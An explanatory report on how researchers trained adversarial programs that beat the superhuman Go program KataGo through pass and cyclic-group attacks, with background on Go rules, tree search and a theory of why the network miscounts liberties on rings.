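# Exploitable superhuman Go programs: capability without robustness

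## What should a reader know about Go and Go programs?

KataGo is a free, open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than the best human professionals. In 2022 and 2023, researchers trained other programs to play against it, and the strongest beat KataGo in more than 97 percent of games at settings where KataGo is superhuman. The same programs lose to human amateurs. They win by causing KataGo to make serious blunders, not by playing Go well (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*).

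The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes the main trick. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large circular structure of stones, then gets it to leave that structure open to capture. To see why a strong program would allow this, a reader needs a few rules of Go and a rough idea of how such programs choose moves.

### The rules on a small board

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones never move, but a player can capture and remove them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Programmers mostly use the Tromp-Taylor rules, a version that *The game of Go* (Tromp, 2014) sets out in ten short statements. A 5 by 5 board is enough to show how they work, with X for Black and O for White.

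```
5  . . . . .
4  . . . . .
3  O O O O O
2  X X X X O
1  . . . X O
   a b c d e
```

Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a chain, which the opponent can only capture whole. The empty points next to a chain are its liberties. Black's five stones form one chain with three liberties (a1, b1 and c1), and White's seven stones form one chain with five (the points of row 4). The opponent captures a chain by filling its last liberty. A chain with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

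Suppose Black moves first and plays b1. The corner space is now two separate points, a1 and c1. Go players call enclosed spaces like these eyes. White gains nothing by playing in either one. A white stone at a1 would have no liberties, and Black's chain would still have one at c1, so the white stone would be removed immediately. White would have to fill both eyes in one turn to capture the chain, which is impossible, so the chain is alive.

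If White plays b1 first, Black can no longer make two eyes. A black stone at a1 or c1 leaves the chain in atari, and White captures it. If Black plays elsewhere, White needs only two more moves to capture it. The chain is dead, although it is still on the board. Black can now save it only by winning a capturing race, in which each side tries to fill the other's liberties first. Black needs five moves to White's two, so Black loses this race. On a full-size board, the chains in such a race can hold dozens of stones, and a miscount by one liberty can lose them all.

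Some shapes would let two players capture and recapture a single stone forever. Go players call this a ko, and the simple ko rule requires a player to move somewhere else before recapturing. Tromp-Taylor has a broader rule, positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones. This also stops longer cycles, such as when a player gives up two stones and then takes back one. KataGo supports both rules, and one of the later attacks depends on the difference between them.

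A player may also pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each player then gets one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty intersection surrounded only by their stones. White, who moves second, gets a bonus called komi, often 6.5 or 7.5 points. The half point prevents ties.

Under strict Tromp-Taylor rules, a dead stone counts until someone captures it, a situation casual players rarely meet. If White plays b1 on the board above and both sides then pass, White scores 18, from eight stones and ten empty points, and Black scores 5, from five stones. The points a1 and c1 touch both colours and count for nobody. Two human players would instead agree that the black stones are dead, remove them, and give White all 25 points. The researchers' first attack exploited the strict rule by getting KataGo to pass too early.

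When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and places two or more handicap stones before White's first move.

### How a program picks a move

Go has about 250 possible moves at a typical turn and roughly 10^170 legal positions, too many for any computer to examine (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, dealt with this by combining neural networks with selective search. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero did not use the human game records that AlphaGo had learned from, and KataGo follows their design.

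The core of such a program is one neural network with two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. The program can choose moves using the policy head alone, which researchers call playing without search. A well-trained network plays well this way, but the program plays much better if it looks ahead.

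The method for looking ahead is Monte Carlo tree search. The program builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time:

1. Starting from the current board, it walks down the tree, at each position following the move with the highest score.
2. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position and runs the network on it.
3. It uses the new estimate to update the average value of every move along the path.

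Each such walk is a visit (also a playout or rollout, with small differences in usage), and the number of visits per move is the usual measure of how much the program searches. After the last one, the program generally plays the move that received the most visits. The score in the first step, in the form that Wu (2019) gives in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, is

score(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √N / (1 + N(c))

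where V(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far after move c, P(c) is the policy head's probability for c, N(c) is the number of visits c has had, and N is the total for all the moves at that point. The first term favours moves that have looked good. The second favours moves that the policy head likes and the search has neglected.

A made-up example shows how strongly the policy head steers the search. Suppose the program has made 100 visits, and values run from 0 to 1. Move A has probability 0.6, value 0.55 and 80 visits, so its score is about 0.63. Move B has probability 0.05, value 0.50 and 4 visits, so it scores 0.61 and will soon be visited again. Move C has probability 0.001 and no visits. KataGo gives an unvisited move a provisional value somewhat below that of the position as a whole, say 0.35, so C scores 0.36. As long as A keeps its value, the program will not try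 C until the total passes about 30,000 visits, even if C is the only move that saves a large group.

In ordinary play, more search reliably makes a program stronger. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, found that doubling their program's visits added about 200 points to its Elo rating. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four.

### Learning from its own search

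The network starts with random weights and no human games. The program plays against itself, searching before it moves, and the games become training data. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI, and the Logic of Programming*, Wu says that the network plays better with search than alone, so training pushes it to predict what the stronger player does. The improved network then makes the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

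In KataGo, leaving out some smaller terms, training minimises

loss = −1.5 × log(q) − Σ π(m) × log p(m)

Here q is the probability that the value head gave to the actual result of the game, π(m) is the share of search visits that went to move m (after some pruning), and p(m) is the policy head's probability for m. Training therefore teaches the value head to predict who wins and the policy head to predict how the search divides its visits among moves.

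Knowing only who won a game gives a network little to learn from, so Wu had the network also predict the final score and which player would own each point of the board at the end. Errors in these predictions show where it misjudged the position. He also saved computing time by running a full search of 600 to 1,000 visits on only a quarter of the turns and a quick search on the rest. A new network replaced the old one if it won at least 100 of 200 test games against it. KataGo therefore played both its training games and its test games against near-copies of itself, and it gets little correction on types of position that rarely arise in such games.

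### How strong KataGo is

Wu, then at the trading firm Jane Street, trained the first KataGo in 19 days on at most 28 Nvidia V100 chips, with about a fiftieth of the computation used for ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero. The project had completed KataGo's three big private runs by mid-2020 and opened training to volunteers that November. In autumn 2026, KataGo's training site listed 1,520 contributors and more than 106 million training games. In August 2026 the project began moving self-play from convolutional networks, which process the board mostly through local neighbourhoods, to transformers, the type of network used in current language models.

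Wang and colleagues first attacked what this report calls the 2022 network, which was the strongest with a reliable rating at the time. They estimate that training it took at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one chip running for one day), about thirty times as many as the original took.

The evidence that KataGo is superhuman comes from its results against another program, ELF OpenGo. Tian and colleagues had an early version of ELF play five games against each of four professionals, ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. ELF used about 80,000 visits a move, while the professionals had no time limit and were paid extra for winning. ELF won all 20 games. Wu then had the 2019 KataGo play a later, stronger version of ELF in three 400-game matches under different time and search settings. KataGo won 239, 246 and 254 games.

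Wang and colleagues used these results and further games between networks to work out where the 2022 network would stand on a rating list of human professionals whose top player had 3,845 points.

| Visits per move | Estimated rating | Human level |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2,738 | Weak professional |
| 8 | 3,063 | Among the world's top 500 |
| More than 128 | Above 3,845 | Beyond any human |
| 512 | 4,500 | About 650 points above the top player |

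The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the calculation rests on two assumptions. The first is that ELF would beat the best human at least nine times in ten, while 20 wins out of 20 only support a win rate of at least about 83 percent at the usual confidence level. The second is that strength is transitive, so that the results of A against B and B against C predict A against C. This is reasonable for players who are all trying to play good Go, but it fails badly for the attackers. The estimate without search can also be checked against a slightly older KataGo network, which ranked around the level of a top-100 European player when playing without search on the online server KGS.

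In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, lost the first game of a match against KataGo and won the next two, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. He had earlier been one of the four professionals who lost every game to ELF. But Shin had two handicap stones against KataGo, a head start of about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). He also had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. The match suggests that KataGo's lead over the best human, at fast settings, is somewhere near two stones. Still, in the games on record here, nobody has overcome that lead by ordinary play in an even game. Below, "superhuman" means stronger than the best people at ordinary Go.

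### Average case and worst case

Match results and ratings measure average-case performance, which is how well a system does on the inputs it typically meets. For a Go program, those are the positions that arise when both sides try to play well. Worst-case performance is how badly someone can make the system do by choosing the inputs. The two can differ greatly. If a program misjudged one kind of position that turns up in one game out of ten thousand, the flaw would barely affect its rating, but an opponent who knew how to steer every game into that position would win nearly every time. Game theorists measure this weakness as exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent of a fixed strategy gains beyond the value of the game.

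Go programs seemed likely to do well on both kinds of performance, and Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It was far stronger than human players. A program that trains by self-play plays millions of games against an opponent that is trying to beat it, so any exploit that is easy to find should turn up and then disappear with further training. In idealised form, self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. An attacker can only place stones or pass, like any other player, on a board that both sides see completely. Search also lets the program check its initial assessment before it commits to a move. Tian and colleagues had seen small warnings in some of ELF's games against professionals, when its estimate of its winning chances dropped suddenly, partly because it misread ladders, which are long sequences of atari. But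 the professionals could not hold on to their advantage, and Wu had built information about ladders into KataGo's input.

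## How was a program trained to beat KataGo?

The attack on KataGo grew out of a position that Michael Dennis, a member of the research team, built by hand. In it, Black has a winning plan that a beginner could follow. Black's stones stand in several separate columns. If White plays between two of them, Black connects those two. Otherwise, Black connects any other two. Eventually the columns join up and enclose a large white group, which Black captures. When KataGo plays both sides from this position, Black loses 40 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the plan, though simple, requires a long series of moves without a mistake.

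A position like this is weak evidence of how KataGo performs as an opponent, because KataGo might never let a game reach it. The team wanted a program that could start from an empty board and lead KataGo into mistakes through ordinary play.

### What the attacker can do

Security researchers call the list of an attacker's powers a threat model. Here, the attacker has to win an ordinary game with legal moves and cannot tamper with the board or with KataGo's inputs or code.

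Gray-box access to KataGo's network gives the attacker one advantage over a tournament opponent. The attacker can submit any position to the network and see the output, but it cannot read the network's weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program, whether downloaded or bought, has this much access to it.

The victim's network also stays fixed, both while the attacker trains and between games. This assumption is realistic, since companies often train an AI model once and then deploy it without changing the weights. It still matters a good deal, because a frozen network cannot learn to look out for a trick, as a human would after losing fifty games to it.

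A version of KataGo that has trained for longer or searches more deeply can beat KataGo, so Wang and colleagues did not count winning alone as success. They tracked how much computing the adversary used as well as how often it won. They also looked for a circle of results, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats a third player, and the third player beats the adversary. If a training method that used less computing had simply produced a better Go player, they would have hesitated to call it an attack.

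Nobody can compute the best possible opponent of KataGo, so its exact exploitability cannot be calculated. Each adversary gives a lower bound on it, since the best opponent must do at least as well.

### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues started from KataGo's own training code. In self-play, a program learns from both sides of its games. In their procedure, which they call victim-play, the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and trained only on the positions where it was the adversary's turn to move. Training on KataGo's moves as well would have taught the adversary to imitate them.

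The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers and 96 channels, while the 2022 network had 40 blocks and 256 channels. Evaluating a position with the adversary's network takes about a fiftieth of the computation.

The bigger change was to the search. An ordinary tree search uses one network for both players, so it assumes that the opponent judges positions as the program itself does. That makes sense in self-play, but it is a poor way to look for an opponent's blind spots. In adversarial Monte Carlo tree search, the walk down the tree works differently depending on whose turn it is:

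1. On the adversary's turns, the search follows the move with the highest score, much as KataGo's search does.
2. On KataGo's turns, it gives the position to KataGo's own network and draws a move at random according to the probabilities from the policy head.

Suppose a trap wins the game unless KataGo finds one particular reply, and KataGo's policy head gives this reply a probability of 0.02. An ordinary search would find this reply and reject the trap. In the adversarial search, about 98 of every 100 walks through the trap continue with a wrong reply. The trap's average value is therefore about 0.98, so the adversary plays it.

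This sampling version, A-MCTS-S, models KataGo perfectly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates its strength when it searches. To correct this, Wang and colleagues wrote a recursive version, A-MCTS-R, which simulates KataGo's search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. This models KataGo better but multiplies the computation by the number of visits simulated. An adversary that makes 600 visits and simulates 100 for KataGo at each turn needs roughly 60,000 extra visits for every move.

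The team trained with the sampling version and used the recursive one mainly to measure how much a better model of the victim helped. They tested it on five games in which the adversary had reached a winning position against KataGo at a million visits but then missed the winning move. The recursive search found that move in two of the five games with 10 simulated visits, and in all five with 100,000.

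The adversary's network began with random weights. Copying KataGo's weights would have violated the threat model, and the team also wanted the adversary to explore strange strategies instead of becoming a slightly better KataGo. A random network loses nearly every game against a competent opponent, but KataGo's extra training targets, the final score and the owner of each point, let the network learn something even from a bad loss.

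The team also started the adversary against easier opponents. KataGo's developers publish networks from every stage of its training, so the adversary could begin against an old, weak network and move to a stronger one each time it won often enough.

- The first run used six networks, all playing without search. It began with one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training and ended with the 2022 network. The adversary moved on each time it won more than half its games.
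- The second run had 28 stages. It began with a much earlier network, as small as the adversary's own, and worked up to the 2022 network without search. From there the victim's network stayed the same and its search grew, from 2 visits to 4, then 8, and eventually to 131,072. Once the victim was searching, the adversary had to win 75 percent of its games to move on.

A group including Finbarr Timbers developed a similar method around the same time and used it against a private copy of AlphaZero.

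### The pass attack

The first training run took about 92,000 games and 20.4 V100 GPU-days, which is 0.13 percent of the compute used to train the 2022 network. The resulting program won 1,047 of 1,048 games against that network playing without search.

According to the team's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary takes a small territory in one corner, lets KataGo have the rest of the board, and scatters a few weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of those stones, but it passes before doing so. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Because the stones are still on the board, the strict scoring rule doesn't count the empty points in KataGo's much larger area, and the adversary wins with its corner.

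Wang and colleagues looked at 250 of these games. KataGo passed and lost in 247, and won the three in which it did not pass. After its last move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5 percent. On average it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move away from losing by about 86. Passing would have been sensible if that prediction had been right.

A neural network much smaller than KataGo's could judge the positions accurately. The adversary's network predicted a win rate of 98.6 percent, and the adversary won 98.8 percent of its games. The team's explanation for KataGo's errors is that these games look very different from any it played against itself.

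The adversary had also learned more than the general plan. The team wrote several simple programs inspired by its play, including one that places stones at random around the edge of the board. As White, this program won 45 percent of its games against the 2022 network without search, largely because of komi. The simple programs almost never won as Black. The trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. A member of the team, a beginner at Go, also tried to copy its strategy by hand. This failed against KataGo as configured for the study, but worked against a bot on the KGS server that ran KataGo with a more permissive setting for passing.

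The pass attack stops working once KataGo uses even a little search. At 8 visits a move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent with the sampling search and 88 percent with the recursive one. At 32 visits, neither version could win. People who use KataGo for serious play or analysis run far more search than that, so the attack was never much of a threat to them.

### Was it only a scoring trick?

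Go players had a more basic objection. *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that KataGo would have won these games under the rules people normally use, with the dead stones removed. On this view, the adversary had exploited a technicality of computer scoring that KataGo's developers had never tried to master. The poster later added that the situation was less clear-cut than it had first seemed.

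Wang and colleagues base their reply on how KataGo was trained. Its self-play games used many combinations of rules, and the network receives the current rules as part of its input. Wang and colleagues chose the version of Tromp-Taylor that was most common in that training because they expected KataGo to be strongest under it. This version automatically removes dead stones inside completely secure territory, but KataGo had not yet secured its territory when it passed.

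The objection is right about Go as people play it, because KataGo had the better position in the ordinary sense and the pass attack gives no reason to think that anyone could outplay it. But KataGo had trained to win under these rules, had them in its input, and still made a move that immediately lost the game. The reply is therefore right that the network failed at the task it was trained for, though the failure is shallow, since a few visits of search are enough to prevent it.

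### A rule against early passing

The team then blocked the attack by writing a rule directly into the program. Under this rule, KataGo may pass only when it has no legal moves outside the territory enclosed by its pass-alive groups. A group is pass-alive if the opponent could not capture it even by making any number of moves in a row, like the black chain with two eyes in the 5 by 5 example.

The pass adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, which confirmed that it had been winning only through the early pass. The patch weakened KataGo only slightly. The patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits.

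The patch had drawbacks. The patched program plays on long after a game is decided, which is tedious for a human opponent. It also has a new weakness involving seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave the area alone. A program that isn't allowed to pass can run out of other moves and have to break the standoff. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version played on and lost by 25.5.

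The team learned this from another adversary, which they had started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights. It learned to set up seki positions repeatedly, which beat the patched program, but it lost to the original. Any later attack on the patched program would therefore need testing on the original too.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues patched KataGo to block the pass trick, then ran the training again. They added the patch to force the adversary to learn a more interesting attack, according to *Cyclic attack* by FAR AI, the research organisation where several of them worked. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it.

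| Adversary | 2022 network | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Original | No search | 1,047 of 1,048 |
| Pass | Patched | No search | 0 of 1,000 |
| Cyclic | Patched | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 |
| Cyclic | Original | No search | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Cyclic | Patched | 4,096 | 95.7 percent |
| Cyclic | Original | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 |

The last row shows the study's main result. At 4,096 visits KataGo is far stronger than any human, yet the adversary won 97.3 percent of the games using only 600 visits. With 1,000 games, the statistical uncertainty is about one percentage point either way. The adversary did slightly better against the original program than against the patched one, so it was not exploiting the patch. It still won most of its games when KataGo used many more visits.

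The scoring objection does not apply here, because KataGo loses a very large number of stones before the game ends. FAR AI's page shows ten games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, by 47.5 to 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5 points. The margins are wide in both directions because the adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap and has almost nothing left if the trap fails.

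Training this adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or 14 percent of the compute used to train the 2022 network. The true share may be lower, since the figure for KataGo is a minimum. The adversary played about 1 million training games, compared with about 57 million for the 2022 network. Its games took a lot of compute because the team also had to run KataGo's searches, which were large in the later stages of training.

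The attack would have worked nearly as well with less compute. After about 750 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 65 percent of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits, and after about 1,200 it won 94 percent. The last thousand GPU-days, spent mostly on training against victims that searched far more, raised this win rate by less than two points.

The cyclic attack was not the first thing the adversary learned. A Go expert on the team went through sample games from different points in the run, which lasted 545 million training steps:

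- In the early games the adversary had no consistent plan. It won when a victim without search miscounted liberties.
- By about 220 million steps it was reliably beating the 2022 network without search. It lured KataGo into forming one huge group with few liberties, surrounded by ko fights and single stones in atari, and captured the group when KataGo missed that it was nearly out of liberties. Against 4,096 visits this almost never worked.
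- From about 270 million steps it relied mostly on rings, but it still struggled against victims that searched.
- Towards 500 million steps it began setting traps that closed more moves in advance, which made them harder for a search to find. Only then did it win consistently at 4,096 visits.

As the adversary got better at beating strong networks in the second stage, it got worse at beating the weakest one. The expert thinks this happened because the weak network, like many human beginners, plays a lot of unnecessary defensive moves. Some of them happened to save the group under attack, although the network showed no sign of having detected the danger.

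### How the claims changed

The study reached these results in stages. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, a 2022 workshop paper by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, reported win rates above 99 percent against KataGo without search and above 80 percent when KataGo searched enough to be "near-superhuman". The first version of the full paper contained only the pass attack.

The next version added the cyclic adversary, which had by then trained against victims with at most 256 visits. It won 77.6 percent of 500 games against the original program at 2,048 visits. The team also repeated its tests of the pass attack under settings closer to real matches. The low win rates against search given above come from the final version of the paper. A further version added the stronger cyclic adversary and its 97.3 percent win rate.

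By the time Wang and colleagues published the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023, they had changed "Professional-Level" in the title to "Superhuman" and added an account of how KataGo's developers tried to fix the flaw.

### Exploitation or strength?

The team had people play against the program to check whether it beat KataGo 97 times in 100 simply by being very good at Go. Tony Wang, a lead author and a novice at the game, beat both adversaries. He beat the pass adversary by 314.5 points as White and 253.5 as Black, according to FAR AI's *Human games*. His margins against the cyclic adversary were smaller, at 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White.

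Because four games by one person are not much evidence, the team also put the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month, where anyone could play it. After more than 2,300 games, it had a rank of around 17 kyu, which is a novice's level. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a complete beginner up to 1 kyu, followed by the stronger dan ranks.

| Winner | Loser | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Human novice | Cyclic adversary | Wang's two games, and the rank of about 17 kyu on KGS |
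| Cyclic adversary | KataGo at 4,096 visits | 973 wins in 1,000 games |
| KataGo at 4,096 visits | Top professionals | Estimated from KataGo's results against ELF OpenGo |

A single scale of playing strength cannot explain these results, because a novice who beats the adversary would then rank above KataGo.

The test against people put the adversary at a disadvantage, because its search always predicts the opponent's moves with KataGo's policy head, even when the opponent is human. It may therefore have set traps for mistakes that humans do not make. Wang and colleagues accept this flaw in the test, but doubt that an accurate model of its human opponents would have helped the adversary much, because it does poorly even against some other versions of KataGo.

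Games against other versions of KataGo are a way to check, without human players, whether an adversary is strong in general. A generally strong player would beat an older, weaker network more easily than the 2022 one. In the pass attack's main training run, however, the adversary's win rate against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training fell to about 22 percent, even as it won nearly every game against the 2022 network. In a separate comparison, the team trained one adversary against each network, and each adversary did better against the network it had trained on.

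## How does the cyclic attack work, and why does KataGo miss it?

The cyclic attack is easiest to follow in a single game. *Game analysis*, a page on the researchers' website, goes through one that the adversary won as White, with commentary by Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team. The adversary was about nine-tenths of the way through its training and used 600 visits a move. KataGo used the 2022 network with the patch against early passing, and 1,600 visits a move.

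### One game from start to finish

The adversary opens badly. By move 9, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90 percent, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.

At move 20, the adversary starts building a small square group in one quarter of the board that is dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it stays near the edge, mostly on the second and third lines, and KataGo takes over the centre. The team suspects that this helps the adversary later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it can ignore many of the adversary's moves there.

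At move 74 the adversary begins to use its dead stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, it surrounds KataGo's stones in the top left. Those stones now form a cyclic group, a chain that loops around and joins itself, and they have no link to the rest of KataGo's position.

KataGo can still save the ring as late as move 189, and would then win by a huge margin. Pelrine thinks someone who had played Go for only a few months might find the right move. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after that it can no longer save the ring. The game lasts another 109 moves, and the adversary wins by 83.5 points.

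Dead stones inside a ring help the attacker because they fill space where the ring could have made eyes, and capturing them takes time. A poster in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a thread on the Online Go Server forum, noticed this when the attack first appeared. KataGo seemed to treat the inner stones as dead, even when it could not capture them quickly enough to matter.

In other games the inner group is alive, which puts the ring in a worse position. The simplified diagram below shows part of a larger board, with X for Black and O for White. In this example, White's outer stones are safe and Black cannot escape through the gaps.

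```
7  O O O . O O O O O
6  O X X X X X X X O
5  O X O O O O O X O
4  O X O . O . O X .
3  . X O O O O O X O
2  O X X X X X X X O
1  O O O O . O O O O
   a b c d e f g h i
```

White's inner group has two eyes, at d4 and f4, so Black can never capture it. Black's ring of 20 stones has no eyes and only four liberties, at a3, d7, e1 and i4, so White can capture the whole ring in four moves. In real games the outer encirclement is usually looser and the ring has more liberties, so KataGo has many chances to defend.

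Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In all ten, the adversary had got KataGo to build a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but let KataGo save it. This was partly because the adversary's search models KataGo as moving without search, so it sometimes predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended for longer. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting to another group. KataGo may have detected the danger in those games, but its moves also look like ordinary moves for finishing off a won game.

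### How late KataGo notices

When KataGo loses this way, it typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent for most of the game. Wang and colleagues found that the estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

Sometimes the estimate swings back and forth before the capture. In a second game on the *Game analysis* page, KataGo played White with 4,096 visits and lost its ring at move 273, after a ko fight. Its estimated chance of winning was 91 percent at move 248, below 1 percent at move 250, and back above 99 percent by move 254. The estimate fell below 1 percent at move 266, returned to 99 percent at move 268, and dropped below 1 percent again at move 272, one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly over the same moves and were less confident.

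Looking ahead does not automatically correct the error, because the search uses the same network to judge the positions it reaches. As long as the value head rates the ring as safe in those positions, its evaluations don't direct visits toward moves that defend the ring.

### How a network could miscount liberties

David Wu, KataGo's author, proposed a theory about the cause in February 2023, in the comments on the LessWrong post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. It starts from the fact that each layer of a convolutional network calculates new values for every point on the board, mostly from the previous layer's values at that point and the eight points around it. Information about a liberty at one end of a long chain therefore needs many layers to reach the other end.

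Wu suggests that the network learned to count liberties by keeping running totals. At each stone, it takes the total from one side, adds any liberties the stone touches, and passes the result to the next stone. It does the same in the opposite direction.

A made-up example shows why this works on a line. Five stones, A to E, form a row, and A, C and E each touch one liberty, so the chain has three. From left to right, the running total is 1 at A, 1 at B, 2 at C and 2 at D. At E, the network adds E's own liberty to get 3. From right to left, it gets 3 at A in the same way. At C, it adds 1 from the left, 1 from the right and C's own liberty, which also makes 3. The totals stop changing after four steps because the row has ended. The method also works on a chain with branches, as long as no branch leads back to the start.

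A ring of stones has no end at which to stop counting liberties. In the diagram above, suppose the network starts a count at d6 with the liberty at d7 and passes it clockwise around the ring, adding the liberties at i4, e1 and a3. The count is 4 when it returns to d6 after 20 steps, and the network then adds d7 a second time. The network also passes another count around the ring in the other direction, adding the same liberties.

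Changing the black stone at b4 to white turns the ring into a bent line of 19 stones but leaves Black with the same four liberties. The table shows the count this method gives at the corner stone b6.

| Steps | Complete ring | Ring broken at b4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 8 | 4 |
| 40 | 16 | 4 |

These numbers only illustrate the theory, since nobody has extracted such a count from KataGo. But the 2022 network has 40 blocks of layers, enough for totals to go around a ring more than once. If the network treated a group with four liberties as if it had 16, the group would look safe, and playing elsewhere for a few extra points would be sensible.

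To count a ring's liberties correctly, the network would have to track which ones it had already counted. Wu expects this to be harder to learn and to use more of the network's capacity. Programmers make a similar mistake when their code explores a set of connected points without marking the ones already visited, so it works on a tree but fails on a loop. Very small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such rings appear in almost every game.

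The same thing could happen with eyes. In *Ars Technica article about go*, a thread on the forum Life in 19x19, luigi quotes an earlier version of the theory. In it, Wu describes the method as walking along the group in every direction and adding up eyes or liberties until the group ends. On a ring, this method could count one eye as two or more. That would be a worse mistake than miscounting liberties, because a group with two eyes is alive almost regardless of what surrounds it.

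### Evidence from edited positions

Wu tested the theory by slightly changing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring, the misjudgement went away, even if the broken ring still enclosed the inner group. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group.

In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, another thread on Life in 19x19, RobertJasiek asked how anyone could know what the network had learned without taking it apart. "Definitely it's not proven!" Wu replied. But KataGo predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, which shows which groups it predicts will survive. Wu had added and removed connections, eyes and liberties in many positions and watched how this prediction changed. The big error appeared when he added the connection that completed a ring, but not when he made the other changes.

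Wang and colleagues found the same effect in a position from a real game. Changing the colour of one stone broke the ring but changed the score by at most one point. Every group kept its liberties and its status as alive or dead, and the best next moves stayed the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

This is strong evidence that the ring itself causes the error, because very little else differs between the boards. It is weaker evidence for the counting theory, since any method that fails on rings would give the same result.

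Some of Wu's older experiments bear more directly on how information travels. He trained small networks with too few layers for information to cross the whole board. When a large group had one or two eyes, these networks predicted that the stones near the eyes would live, but their predictions were less certain for more distant stones in the same chain. This makes no sense in Go, since a chain lives or dies as a whole, but it is what one would expect if information about an eye spreads along the chain step by step and the network has too few steps to reach the distant stones.

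### Looking inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked at the network's activations, the values it calculates between input and output. In each layer, every channel is a grid with one value for each point on the board. They compared the activations in two ways:

- They gave the 2022 network pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one with a broken or incomplete ring.
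- They gave the same ring position to nine versions of KataGo, from before and after the 2022 network. The two newest had trained on positions with rings.

The two newest versions differed from the 2022 network much more than the others did. The differences were small in roughly the first 11 layers and became large around layer 21. In layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out when the team kept the 2022 network but broke the ring.

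The team also ran two checks. When the ring was safe for other reasons, the difference in these channels was fainter but still visible. When the ring was already broken in both positions and the team moved an irrelevant stone, nothing unusual appeared. So the channels seem to respond to rings in particular, and not to any small change on the board.

Two different comparisons led to the same few channels, so the channels are probably related to the flaw. But the team did not test whether changing the channels' values would correct KataGo's judgement. The networks also start to diverge several layers before layer 26, so the error may begin earlier and only show up most clearly there. The team did not establish what the channels calculate, so they could not confirm that the network counts liberties more than once.

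### How rarely rings matter

If the theory is right, self-play should have done little to teach KataGo a better method. Wu estimates that a large ring whose safety is in doubt occurs in fewer than 0.1 percent of natural games. He says a notable case comes up in top professional play only once every few years and is usually news in the Go world.

Wu's figure is an estimate from experience. The 2022 network trained on about 57 million games, so at a rate of one in a thousand, its training data would still have included about 57,000 games with rings. But training rewards average accuracy, so the network loses little by using a method that works in more than 99.9 percent of games, especially as some of the groups in the remaining games turn out to be alive anyway.

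KataGo's response to training on more cyclic groups supports this part of the explanation. From December 2022, about 0.08 percent of its self-play games started from positions with such groups, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, Wu saw the network's predictions change dramatically for many of these positions. In one example from *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, the policy head's probability for the correct move rose from 2 to 7.8 percent over three successive networks.

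The improvement began with positions just before the capture and spread to earlier ones. This order makes sense because a network that cannot recognise that a ring will be captured in a move or two has no basis for predicting the capture twenty moves ahead. About 22 networks into this training, KataGo was only starting to learn about rings with larger eyes attached.

As Wu points out, the large effect of such a small share of games suggests that rings had been much rarer before. It also shows that the network could learn at least some of what it had been missing. But a network with some other flaw in how it judged rings might have improved in the same way.

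### Is miscounting the whole story?

Wu was only a little over 70 percent confident that his account was broadly right. The LessWrong post expressed doubt that it could be complete, because KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu answered that KataGo solves those problems when there is no large ring and fails when there is one, which points to the ring as the cause. He is right, but this does not show how the ring makes KataGo fail.

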